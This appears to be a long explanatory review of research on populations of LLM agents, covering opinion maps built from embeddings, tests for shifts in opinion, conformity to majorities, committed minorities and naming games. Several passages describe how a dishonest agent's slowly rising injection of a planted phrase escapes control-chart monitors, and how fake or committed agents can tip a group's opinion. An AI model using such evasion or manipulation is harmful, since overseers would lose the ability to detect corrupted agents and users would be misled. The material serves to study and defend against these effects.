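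With one question and one answer per agent, step 4 gives the distance table that the flower experiment used to pick partners. If two agents' average answers are 3 apart on one of two questions and 4 apart on the other, the agents are $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ apart overall. Distances grow with the number of questions, so *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) divides them by $\sqrt{M}$.

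Only the distances between points on the map are meaningful. Rotating or flipping the map leaves them unchanged, so an axis need not correspond to anything like left and right in politics. In a population near consensus, the points lie close together. Polarisation appears as two separate clusters, and persistence appears as points that stay apart over time.

Two identical agents will still be measured as a small distance apart, because their answers vary at random. Averaging 25 answers per question cuts this random distance to a fifth of what it would be with one answer per question. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) gives conditions under which a map made from sampled answers approaches the map that unlimited answers would produce. But averaging also loses information, so an agent that praises roses half the time and tulips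 the other half may end up near one that always gives a lukewarm answer about both.

### Three agents before and after an exchange

Suppose agents A, B and C answer a list of questions, exchange views, and answer the same list again. These distances are invented:

| Pair | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 6 | 2 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 |
| A and C | 10 | 6 |

In each column the two smaller distances add up to the largest, so the agents fit on a line. Before the exchange, A can be at 0, B at 6 and C at 10. Afterwards, A can be at 0, B at 2 and C at 6. The average distance has fallen from 6.7 to 4, so the agents have become more alike.

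The two maps do not show which agents moved. A may have moved 4 units towards the others, or B and C may both have moved 4 units towards A. Bridgeford and Helm resolve this by also computing distances between answers from different dates, such as A's old and new answers. They place every agent at every date on one joint map. If A's two sets of answers are 4 apart and the other agents' answers have not changed, A moved from 0 to 4 while B stayed at 6 and C at 10.

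Movement and alignment are separate quantities. If all three agents moved 5 units in the same direction, each would have changed its answers, but they would be no closer to agreement. Measuring social alignment requires comparing agents' answers with each other, not only with their own earlier answers.

### Similar words and opposite opinions

These measurements depend on the embedding model, and embedding models capture a text's topic better than its stance. For example, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get very similar embeddings.

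Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave three embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it. In one test, 39.7% of the arguments that the best model returned were on the right topic but took the wrong side. A search that ignored the side would be wrong half the time if the collection held equal numbers of arguments for and against. Further training on suitable examples cut the error to 2%, so embedding models can learn to tell the two sides apart.

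The same weakness would distort a map of agents, although comparing agents is a different task from finding arguments. Two agents with opposite views on abortion could appear close together because they discuss the same laws in the same tone, while two that agree could appear far apart because one is blunt and the other long-winded. Researchers can test for this by labelling the stance of a sample of answers and checking whether agents with the same stance are closer together on the map.

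### How the questions shape the map

In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) trained 100 variants of a small language model on Yahoo Answers posts. Half were trained on posts about politics and government, and half were not. With five questions about politics, the map separated the two groups clearly. With five questions on topics outside the training data, the separation was much weaker, though a classifier could still beat chance.

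They also derive how many questions are enough to detect differences between models. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the possible questions don't reveal a particular difference. The chance that $m$ randomly chosen questions all miss it is $\rho^m$. If the models differ in $r$ separate ways, each with the same $\rho$, the chance of missing at least one is at most $r\rho^m$. For one difference and $\rho = 0.7$, five questions miss it 17% of the time and 20 questions miss it less than 0.1% of the time.

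Asking more questions does not always help, because irrelevant ones add random differences. If two agents differ by a random 0.5 on each of 100 questions, they are 5 apart. A real disagreement of 3 on one question raises that distance only to 5.8. A population may agree about chocolate but be split over immigration, so a claim that its agents share a perspective is incomplete without the list of questions.

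### Testing for a shift in one agent or a group

Bridgeford and Helm tried their method on 99 simulated members of the US Congress. Each agent runs on Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral, and has a database of one real member's tweets. For each of 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, a program showed each agent the two most relevant tweets posted by then and told it to answer as that politician. At each date, every agent answered 100 questions each on public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate, 25 times per question, for a total of about 3.5 million answers per topic.

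To test whether an agent changed between two dates, researchers measure how far the point representing it moved. For each question, a program then pools the agent's answers from both dates and splits them at random into two new sets, and it measures the distance again. Repeating this many times shows how far the point would move by chance. If 29 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+29)/(1+1000) \approx 0.03$.

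The test raised a false alarm 5–10% of the time on artificial data in which nothing had changed, although its target was 5%. Among 99 agents, that would mean roughly five to ten false alarms in each interval. A stricter version builds the map from half of the answers and runs the test on the other half. It keeps false alarms near 5% but misses more real changes. With ten answers per question, it found 68% of real changes, compared with 83% for the ordinary test. With 50 answers, it found 94%, compared with 97%.

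The test also often misses changes that affect only a few questions. In a simulation with 20 questions, it detected a shift 93% of the time when every question was affected. When a shift of the same size affected about one question in 20, it detected the shift only 8% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. With a long questionnaire on public health, the test could easily miss that an agent had changed its mind about one vaccine.

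In the Congress data, the agents changed on all three topics, even candy, but the timing differed. Bridgeford and Helm ranked the 13 intervals by how far the agents moved on average, then compared that ranking with how close each interval was to April 2021, the midpoint of the first two years of the pandemic. The rank correlation was 0.51 for public health (p = .014), 0.34 for general politics (p = .11) and 0.01 for candy (p = .96). With so few intervals, the gap between public health and general politics could be chance, but the contrast with candy is better supported.

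They repeated the group analysis with four embedding models, which ranked the intervals almost identically (correlations above 0.99). The ranking is therefore not a quirk of one model, though all four could share a weakness. One of the four is a version of BGE-Large, which Sparacino and colleagues also tested. In one of their tests, before further training, only 42% of the arguments it returned were on both the right topic and the right side.

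For groups, Bridgeford and Helm compare the whole cloud of points at two dates. Their statistic is

$$\delta = 2\bar{D}_{tt'} - \bar{D}_t - \bar{D}_{t'}$$

where $\bar{D}_{tt'}$ is the average distance between different agents at different dates, and $\bar{D}_t$ and $\bar{D}_{t'}$ are the average distances between agents at the same date. To see what values occur by chance, a program randomly swaps the two dates for about half of the agents and recomputes $\delta$ many times. This is far cheaper than testing every agent, and the results broadly agreed with the combined individual tests.

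Suppose a large group has half its agents at 0 and half at 10, and everyone moves to 5. The average position stays the same, but $\delta = 2 \times 5 - 5 - 0 = 5$. If the group instead starts at 5 and splits evenly between 0 and 10, $\delta$ is again 5. The test therefore detects that the group has changed, but not whether it has converged or polarised. The average distance within each date does show the direction, since it falls from 5 to 0 when the group converges and rises from 0 to 5 when it splits.

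The model's weights stayed fixed, so the shift on public health must come from the changing tweets. Bridgeford and Helm argue that the pandemic caused the shift, since the virus spread independently of what members of Congress thought. But 99 people who each reacted to the pandemic without influencing each other could produce the same map. The simulated politicians never talk to each other. The real ones do, but the data don't show who influenced whom. The 2024 study of 25 models offers better evidence of influence, because the researchers changed which models could communicate and the positions on the map changed with the network. Other experiments separate influence from shared bias more directly.

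### Watching a population over time

Monitoring a population that keeps changing requires comparing more than two dates. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) measure how much the whole map differs between every pair of steps, then map those differences to reduce the population at each step to a single number. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, tracks this number and raises an alarm when it strays too far from its earlier average, for example by more than three standard deviations.

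Their population consists of five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Of the 50 factual questions, 40 have permanent answers and 10 have answers that change from time to time. Each agent starts with a fifth of the answers and can learn the rest only from the other agents. At each step, it picks a partner, asks five questions and stores the useful replies.

When agents kept the first answer they learned, their positions on the map soon stopped changing, but they got only about 20% of the changing questions right, which matches the share of those questions for which each agent receives updates directly. A stable map can therefore mean that agents have stopped learning. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better, and their positions kept moving.

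Because of this movement, a chart with fixed limits, computed from steps 100 to 300, kept raising alarms over ordinary learning. Recomputing the limits from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided this, but the limits then also adapted to harmful changes. From step 400, one agent gave a planted phrase instead of real answers, with a probability that rose to 75%. The chart caught the change when the rise took 10 steps. When the rise took 800 steps, the number stayed mostly within the limits, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and did not recover.

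Moving limits miss a slow change because the change also shifts the mean and widens the limits. Suppose the number rises by $v$ at every step. The average of the last 200 values is then $100.5v$ below the next one, and the rise alone gives those 200 values a standard deviation of about $57.9v$. However large $v$ is, the next value is on average at most 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so a limit of three standard deviations will rarely catch the rise. A rise can stand out only at its beginning, while most of the 200 values still come from before it, and a slow rise begins too gradually to stand out even then.

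Helm and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough dishonest agents, a sufficiently slow attack can shift the population by any amount up to a ceiling and leave the alarm rate almost unchanged. The proof assumes, among other things, that the undisturbed number varies independently from step to step, which was not true in their own simulation.

They also simulated much larger populations, replacing the language model with a simple rule to save money. In one set of runs, 100 of 100,000 agents spread the planted phrase, and each agent had about 1,000 contacts. The phrase reached the databases of 57% of the other agents, yet alarms were no more frequent than in populations without an attack. How well this result carries over to real agents depends on the rule. Under the rule, an agent that retrieves the phrase for the same question repeats it 80% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-4o-mini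 did.

Even when an alarm goes off, the chart does not show which agent caused it. A separate chart for each agent might, but each added chart would produce its own false alarms. The researchers also computed the map used in the published charts after the run, from all steps at once. Live monitoring would need a map with fixed coordinates from an earlier reference period, and an attacker already active in that period could distort the map.

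## Agents shown how everyone else has chosen

An agent in the flower experiment sees one answer at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia instead showed each agent the current choice of every other agent, then had it choose again. They posted the study in 2024, and *Science Advances* published it in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*. Each choice is a single letter, so it can be measured without an embedding model.

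### Fifty agents and two letters

At the start, half the agents support the letter k and half support z. A program then repeats three steps:

1. It picks one agent at random.
2. It gives the model a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the letter each one supports.
3. It tells the model to reply with the opinion it wants to support, and records the reply as that agent's new letter.

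In a group of 50, a round consists of 50 of these updates, so each agent gets one turn per round on average. The agents remember nothing from earlier turns, and the prompt does not mention agreement or majorities. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that each agent had about ten turns. Groups of 50 running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement. Groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo never did, and their split fluctuated around 50%.

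Models tend to prefer "yes" to "no", so the researchers named the two opinions with letters instead. Models also have small preferences between letters, so at each step the program swaps the two names with probability one half. An agent that always answers "k" then supports each opinion half the time. A shared preference for "k" therefore cannot bring the group to agreement, and any agreement must come from the list of other agents' choices.

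The prompt leaves out the agent's own current letter, which limits what the experiment can show about agents changing their minds. An agent that last chose k gets almost the same prompt as one that last chose z, so neither can deliberately stick to its choice. In an evenly split group of 50, the omission also pushes agents slightly towards switching, because each one sees 24 others on its own side and 25 on the other.

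Some later designs do include the agent's own view. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), the prompt includes the agent's previous opinion and message, with an explicit option to keep or change that opinion. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, fitted 800 decisions by a DeepSeek model in a simulated social network and found that the agent's own earlier stance had about twice the weight of the posts it saw (1.17 versus 0.60). Agents that know their own opinion would probably follow a majority less readily than the agents in the letter experiment.

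### The majority force

If $N_a$ of the $N$ agents support the first opinion and $N_b$ support the second, the group opinion is

$$m = \frac{N_a - N_b}{N}$$

It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for full agreement. With 30 agents against 20, $m = 0.2$. The adoption probability $P(m)$ is the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion when the group opinion is $m$. For all ten models, the researchers could describe it with one formula:

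$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and the majority force $\beta$ sets how steep it is. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and at very large $\beta$ it nearly always picks whichever opinion is ahead. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

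With $\beta = 2$ and $m = 0.2$, $\tanh(0.4) = 0.38$ and $P = 0.69$, so a majority of 60% attracts 69% of the new choices. Under the voter model's random copying, it would attract only 60%, and the split would stay the same on average.

This comparison also explains why $\beta = 1$ is a threshold. Near an even split, $\tanh(\beta m)$ is close to $\beta m$, so $P$ is about $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta m$, while random copying gives exactly $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}m$. Agents therefore follow a slight majority more than random copying would when $\beta > 1$, so the majority grows, and less when $\beta < 1$, so the group drifts back towards an even split. For example, when $\beta = 0.5$, an option held by 60% of agents gets 55% of the new choices.

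### Why large groups fall short of full agreement

A majority force above 1 produces a lasting majority, but the majority stops growing when $m = \tanh(\beta m)$. For $\beta = 2$ this happens at $m = 0.957$, with about 98% of agents on one side. A group of 50 then has one dissenter on average, and often none, while a group of 1,000 has about 21.

Suppose everyone else agrees. An agent still chooses the other letter with probability

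$$1 - P(1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2\beta}} \approx e^{-2\beta}$$

A group of $N$ agents then has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any moment. That number equals one when

$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

Above this value, random variation soon removes the last dissenter. Far below it, full agreement requires dozens of agents to choose the majority letter at about the same time, and the average wait for that grows exponentially with group size. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia reach the same threshold in another way, by comparing the gap between the resting point and full agreement with the typical size of the group's random fluctuations.

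| Group size | Majority force needed for full agreement |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 1.70 |
| 80 | 2.19 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 |
| 10,000 | 4.61 |

A group of 1,000 at $\beta = 2$ counts as a failure because it never becomes unanimous in practice, yet 98% of its agents agree, which many researchers would call consensus. Between the two thresholds, the theory predicts one large majority and a small set of dissenters whose members keep changing. Below $\beta = 1$, it predicts a roughly even split, with agents constantly switching sides. The agents don't know what they chose before, so they can't stick to a decision. AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, instead describes oversized groups as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision.

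### How large a group can agree

For most of the ten models, the majority force fell as the list got longer. The force needed for full agreement rises with group size, so the two meet at some size, which the researchers call the critical group size. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, puts it at around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, roughly 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group the researchers tried, so its critical size is higher.

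Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The researchers tried five wordings of the prompt and three sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's word choices are. Temperature made little difference, and the strongest models behaved similarly under most wordings. But for Llama 3 70B, two of the five wordings produced very different curves that the tanh formula fits poorly. Its limit of 30 therefore depends on the particular prompt as much as on the model.

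Critical group size rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. To check whether weaker models were failing because they could not count letters in a long list, the researchers asked each model which letter was most frequent. With lists of 501 letters in which k made up between 40% and 60%, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo does not follow the majority even in groups of 20. Counting ability therefore cannot explain the difference between those two models, which the researchers attribute to the social wording of the prompt.

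Itkin repeated the experiment on six models and reached a different conclusion. When the prompt for GPT-4o also stated how many agents held each opinion, its majority force no longer fell with group size. Itkin infers that the decline arises when the model reads the list, before it makes a choice. However, GPT-4o also showed no decline when the prompt asked only which opinion was more common, so it can evidently find the majority in a long list when asked to. It seems to do so less reliably when asked which opinion it wants to support. Stating the tally may help by drawing attention to the majority, but Itkin did not separately test the effect of the added sentence.

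All the models in the original study date from 2024 or earlier. Among newer ones, Itkin found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified even slight majorities perfectly at every group size measured. If 50 such agents start evenly split, the first to take a turn sees 24 others on its own side and 25 on the other, so it switches. Each remaining agent on the losing side then switches on its next turn, and the whole group agrees in about four rounds. A group of 1,000 takes about seven.

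DeepSeek's chat model had a steady majority force of about 1.9. Itkin lists it as having no critical size either, based on $\beta = 1$, the threshold for a lasting majority. Under the original study's stricter threshold, a force of 1.9 gives full agreement only in groups of up to about 45 agents. Neither conclusion is secure, because a single $\beta$ seems to fit the newer data poorly. Itkin reports that agents always followed a majority of 75% to 25%, but the formula with $\beta = 1.9$ predicts that they would do so 87% of the time. If agents really do always follow strong majorities, even very large DeepSeek groups could become unanimous.

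Itkin's limits for older models also differ widely from the published ones. For GPT-4o, Itkin's limit is about 900 agents, while the published limit is 80. The different criterion accounts for some of the gap, and Itkin notes that the method overestimates the majority force in small groups. The two sets of results agree more on which models have a limit than on how large it is.

The press release compares the limit of 1,000 with Dunbar's number, which it puts at 150 to 200 and which estimates how many social relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is weak because picking the letter at the top of a running count requires no relationships, and 1,000 people shown the same count might agree just as easily. Öz points out that people coordinate through language, institutions and shared goals, none of which these agents had.

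De Marzo told Dolan that the set-up has "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer", and expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That may not be true when the goals conflict. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents with assigned colour preferences saw only their neighbours in a network. Most models still followed the local majority, but some groups got stuck without reaching overall agreement, with most agents surrounded by their own colour. Showing each agent the whole group's choices prevents this, because every agent then sees nearly the same majority.

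### When agents lean towards one opinion

Few real choices are as empty as k or z. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran almost the same procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of meaningful opinions, such as "tax the rich" and "lower taxes". Six pairs had no political content, such as pizza and pasta. The adoption probability now needs a second number, the bias $h$:

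$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big) + 1\right]$$

A positive $h$ means that the agents lean towards the first opinion. The probability $P$ is one half when $m = -h$, so with $h = 0.2$ the second opinion must lead by 60% to 40% before an agent is equally likely to choose either. The formula fitted nearly all combinations of model and opinion pair.

From an even start, a group with positive $h$ moves towards the first opinion. But if nearly all agents already hold the second opinion, the majority force pulls the other way, and the group may stay there. The group opinion comes to rest where $m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)]$. Solving for $h$ gives

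$$h = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(m)}{\beta} - m$$

where artanh undoes tanh. For any negative $m$, this is the bias at which the group could rest there. As $m$ moves from 0 towards −1, the right-hand side rises to a peak and then falls. If the actual bias is above that peak, no resting point remains on the negative side, and the group must return to the opinion it favours. The peak lies at $m = -\sqrt{1-1/\beta}$, so a group can be trapped only if $\beta > 1$ and

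$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

The limit is $0.707 - 0.441 \approx 0.27$ for $\beta = 2$ and 0.43 for $\beta = 3$, so agents that conform more strongly can remain trapped in a choice that goes against a stronger preference of their own. The table shows the formula's predictions for a large group with $\beta = 2$.

| Bias towards the first opinion | From an even start | From 95% on the second opinion |
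| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98% on either opinion | 98% stay on the second |
| 0.2 | 99% on the first | 94% stay on the second |
| 0.3 | 99% on the first | 99% move to the first |

At $h = 0.2$, a majority for the second opinion grows to 94% if it starts above about 72%, and collapses if it starts below that. In a group of 50 trapped in this majority, about three agents dissent at any time, and the group can escape only if chance raises that number to about 14. This will happen eventually, but the wait gets much longer as groups grow.

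### Gender, energy and seven starting splits

The clearest test, by De Marzo and colleagues, used groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They ran 25 groups from each of seven starting splits between two opinions. When the opinions were "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started on biological sex classification, some groups ended on one opinion and some on the other. When 45 started on biological sex classification, virtually all groups stayed with it.

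With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model moved to renewable energy from every starting split, because its bias on that pair is too strong for it to get trapped. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, did not get trapped on the gender pair either. The outcome therefore depends on the combination of model and topic.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the trapping region for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The last two are small models, and the researchers turned reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and set it to minimal for GPT-5 mini. Larger models tended to have a higher majority force and more pairs at risk. These results don't show how current models behave when they reason before answering.

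These shares come from the formula, so the researchers checked the formula against full simulations. For each model they picked 20 opinion pairs at random and ran ten groups per pair, with 95% of agents starting on the opinion the model disfavours. The calculated limit separated the pairs where groups stayed on that opinion from those where they returned to the favoured one. This is good evidence for the theory, because the researchers had measured $\beta$ and $h$ from single answers to fixed lists and did not adjust them to match the simulations.

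In every trapped run, though, the researchers chose the starting majority. Groups that began evenly split did not move to the disfavoured opinion, so "at risk" means that a group could stay with that opinion once something else had led it there.

De Marzo and colleagues use "misalignment" in their title for any group that ends up on the opposite side from where it would go after an even start. By that definition, agents that favour pizza but stick with pasta are misaligned, although no human value is at stake. On a contested political question, it's far from obvious that the model's initial leaning matches human values. The experiment shows that conformity can override a model's leaning, but whether this is harmful depends on the leaning.

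### Checks on wording, temperature and size

De Marzo and colleagues used three of the opinion pairs to test whether the curves depend on details of the set-up. They introduced the list in five ways, ranging from "your fellow AI assistants" to a bare instruction, and all five gave the same S-shape in the three models tested. However, the fitted $\beta$ and $h$ changed enough to move some pairs into or out of the trapping region, so the S-shape is a more reliable finding than whether any one pair falls in that region. Three sampling temperatures between 0.1 and 0.5 gave nearly identical curves in two models.

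Group size had the opposite effect from the letter experiment. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed the same or rose slightly, and the bias shrank. This may be because newer models read long lists better, as Itkin's results also suggest, but the opinions also differed between the experiments. On these figures, larger groups are at least as easy to trap as groups of 50. Larger groups also became more predictable in naming games, where agents meet in pairs, according to a report from City St George's, University of London.

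### How much the content of an opinion matters

The agents in both studies see labels but no arguments. An agent may read "fossil fuels" 45 times without seeing a reason to prefer them, so the agents do not persuade one another. Each agent knows only how many others chose each side and what it associates with the label from training. The label's influence varies greatly between experiments.

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed small models on a grid, where each agent saw only its four neighbours and chose "yes" or "no". The agents' own bias far outweighed their neighbours' influence. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, the fitted values imply that an agent whose four neighbours all said "no" would still say "yes" about 94% of the time. In the terms used here, its $\beta$ is about 1.4 and its $h$ about 2. An agent with $h$ above 1 favours "yes"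 even when all its neighbours say "no", because a unanimous group only reaches $m = -1$. Such a population agrees on "yes" with hardly any imitation. This result does not contradict the letter experiment, whose designers avoided "yes" and "no" because of this bias.

Current models show a similar range within a single task. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. To measure which words each model preferred and how strongly, they asked it to fill the blank in a sentence 100 times. Then they offered it a choice of four words, first with no other information and then with the answers of up to ten invented participants. The participants all chose the same word, one that the model had picked less often than a competing word when alone.

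With ten participants, seeing everyone else choose a word made the models 49 percentage points more likely to choose it if it was another of their own preferred words. The rise was 30 points for a word the model had never produced but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 conformed least, with a rise of 33 points for its other preferred words, and Gemini 3.8 Flash conformed most, with a rise of 73 points. Going from five participants to ten made little difference on average.

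The test covers only ten sentences. The participants never respond, so it shows how single agents react, not how a population develops. But it shows that today's strongest models still follow a unanimous group when the alternative seems plausible to them. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps might lead a model to a distant answer, but they did not test this.

A question with a right answer should work like a strong bias, but the evidence conflicts. Dolan describes a study, also co-written by De Marzo, based on Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people heard others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Models that were always right alone often gave the wrong answer after reading that a group had chosen it, and did so more often if the group were "scientists" than if they were "kids". In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*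 (2026), by contrast, two Llama models went along with a unanimous wrong majority in less than 1% of trials. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the Asch experiment, which suggests that it was reproducing a famous result from its training data. Models can therefore conform in such tests because they recognize the test, as well as because the group influences them.

### Opinions that outlast the agents who introduced them

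Committed agents can push a trapped majority to switch opinions. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents that had settled on self-identification. The ordinary agents switched and kept the new opinion after the committed agents were removed. On the energy pair, the group returned to renewable energy once the committed agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

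This dependence on past conditions is called hysteresis. The standard example is a magnet that stays magnetised after the outside field disappears. No agent remembers the committed agents, but each one chooses after reading a list of the others' current opinions, and those opinions result from the earlier pressure.

The theory also predicts how many committed agents it takes. Let $z$ be the number of committed agents per ordinary agent, and let $s$ be 1 or −1 depending on which opinion they support. Every agent now reads a list whose group opinion is

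$$m_{\text{tot}} = \frac{m + zs}{1+z}$$

and the ordinary agents settle where $m = \tanh[\beta(m_{\text{tot}}+h)]$. As $z$ increases, the resting point on the side the committed agents oppose eventually disappears, and the group tips over.

For $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$ again, with 50 ordinary agents on their favoured opinion, solving the equation numerically gives a tipping point at $z \approx 0.40$, or about 20 committed agents. After these leave, about 94% of the ordinary agents stay on the disfavoured opinion. Bringing them back takes a $z$ of only about 0.04 in the other direction, which is two or three agents. A group this close to the limit is therefore much harder to push into the trap than to get out of it. With a weaker bias, the numbers of committed agents needed in the two directions are closer together, and with no bias each is about ten.

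If $h$ is above the limit of 0.27, the group reverts on its own as soon as the committed agents leave, as happened with the energy pair.

To measure the tipping points, the researchers started with 30 agents committed to one opinion, gradually reduced them to zero, added up to 30 committed to the other opinion, and then reversed the sequence. On the gender pair, the group switched at different points in each direction, so with the same number of committed agents it could hold either opinion, depending on what had come before. Across models and opinion pairs, individual tipping points scattered around the predicted values, but the averages followed the theory closely. For some pairs, committed agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to switch it.

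A small committed minority does not always win over the rest of the population, in these groups or in others. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that making 10% of a population committed moved its final average opinion by at most 0.15. The committed agents mainly prevented agreement, and in groups running on a Llama model the consensus rate fell from 100% to zero. In the worked example, 10% is also well below the tipping point, so the theory predicts that nearly all ordinary agents would keep their opinion.

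The committed agents do not have to be real, because an agent responds to the list in its prompt. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a few very active accounts could fill much of such a list, or that someone could invent the whole list and show it to a single model. A false list shown to a single model changes only the answers it gives while reading that list. In a population, those answers go into the lists that other agents read, and a large enough majority can then persist after the false entries are gone.

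## Pairs of agents settling on a shared name

In the naming game, which the computer scientist Luc Steels introduced in 1995, an agent sees only one partner at a time, rather than the whole group's choices as in the list experiments. Two agents meet, each picks a name for the same thing, and they succeed if the names match. After many meetings, the whole population may use one name without anyone counting votes or proposing a winner.

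A shared name is a convention, meaning a choice between options that work equally well as long as everyone picks the same one. Driving on the left, for example, makes sense only where other drivers do it. An agent whose name doesn't match its partner's therefore has a reason to change it. An agent that hears a different opinion may have no such reason, since a person can be alone in an opinion about taxes and lose nothing by it.

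### How a match spreads

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with 24 agents and ten letters as names. Each encounter goes like this:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. The program shuffles the list of letters every time, so no letter benefits from its position.
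3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's record gains the two letters and the result, and anything older than five encounters drops out.

Each agent reads a prompt that describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and answers which letter Player 1 should choose. The game's points exist only as text in that prompt. The prompt never mentions a population, so an agent has a reason to match its partner but none to seek agreement across the group.

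In a version with two letters, Q and M, Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, chooses after different histories. Here are four imaginary agents that follow those measurements:

| Who meets | Letters chosen | Most likely next choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Q and M | A: M (95%), B: Q (99.5%) |
| C and D | M and M | C and D: M (99%) |
| A and C | M and M | A and C: M (over 99%) |
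| B and D | Q and M | B: M (85%), D: Q (84%) |

Both agents in a pair repeat their letter after a match and usually switch after a mismatch. After four encounters, three agents lean towards M, the same number that chose M at the start. A and B traded letters when they failed to match, and so did B and D. If agents always took their last partner's letter, the totals would never change and the group would never agree.

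To reach agreement, agents must consider more than their last encounter. Suppose D now meets C, and D chooses Q while C chooses M. C's partners have chosen M twice and Q once, and so have D's. If both follow the majority, they will choose M next time, and the whole group will then use M. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that a rule of this kind, called fictitious play, described agents' choices well. An agent following this rule expects its next partner to act as its recent partners did. The rule fitted better than one in which agents repeat whatever has earned them the most points.

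If agents kept using the first letter that matched, this would also prevent agreement, because different pairs start with different matches. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected to the experiment on the grounds that models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that when several models were asked whom they thought they were playing, every answer named a single opponent. When Barrie and Törnberg asked a model for the best strategy, it recommended repeating whatever had matched, which would keep a population divided for the same reason if all agents did it strictly. The agents must therefore be doing something more flexible, which weakens the objection but does not rule out subtler effects of training.

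### A preference that appears only in company

Ashery and colleagues tested four models, and populations of each one settled on a shared name. Populations of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 population rounds. In each round, every agent played once or twice on average. Llama-2-70b-Chat, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a name, at a similar speed per agent.

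Agents sometimes settled on a name because they already shared a preference for it. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on "A", which nearly all of them preferred before interacting with other agents. When the choice was limited to ten letters that did not include "A", Llama-2 and Claude agents showed no detectable preference in their first choice, but their populations still settled on some letters much more often than others.

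In the two-letter game, Llama-3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. After one encounter they still showed no clear preference. After two, they chose M 56% of the time on average across the eight main histories.

The preference comes from how the model responds to a mixed record. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped (Q against M, then M against Q), it chose Q in only 45%. M therefore gains whenever agents have met both letters, which makes further matches on M more likely. Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

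*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) repeats the test in its preprint supplement, using Llama-3.1 before instruction training. The model initially had no preference between two random strings, but it strongly preferred one by the second encounter. Instruction training therefore cannot be the only cause.

Agents agree on a name because they imitate their partners' choices. The model responds unevenly to those choices, and this bias helps determine which name the agents settle on. A questionnaire given to single agents would miss the bias, because it appears only after agents have a history of interactions.

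### Overturning a convention

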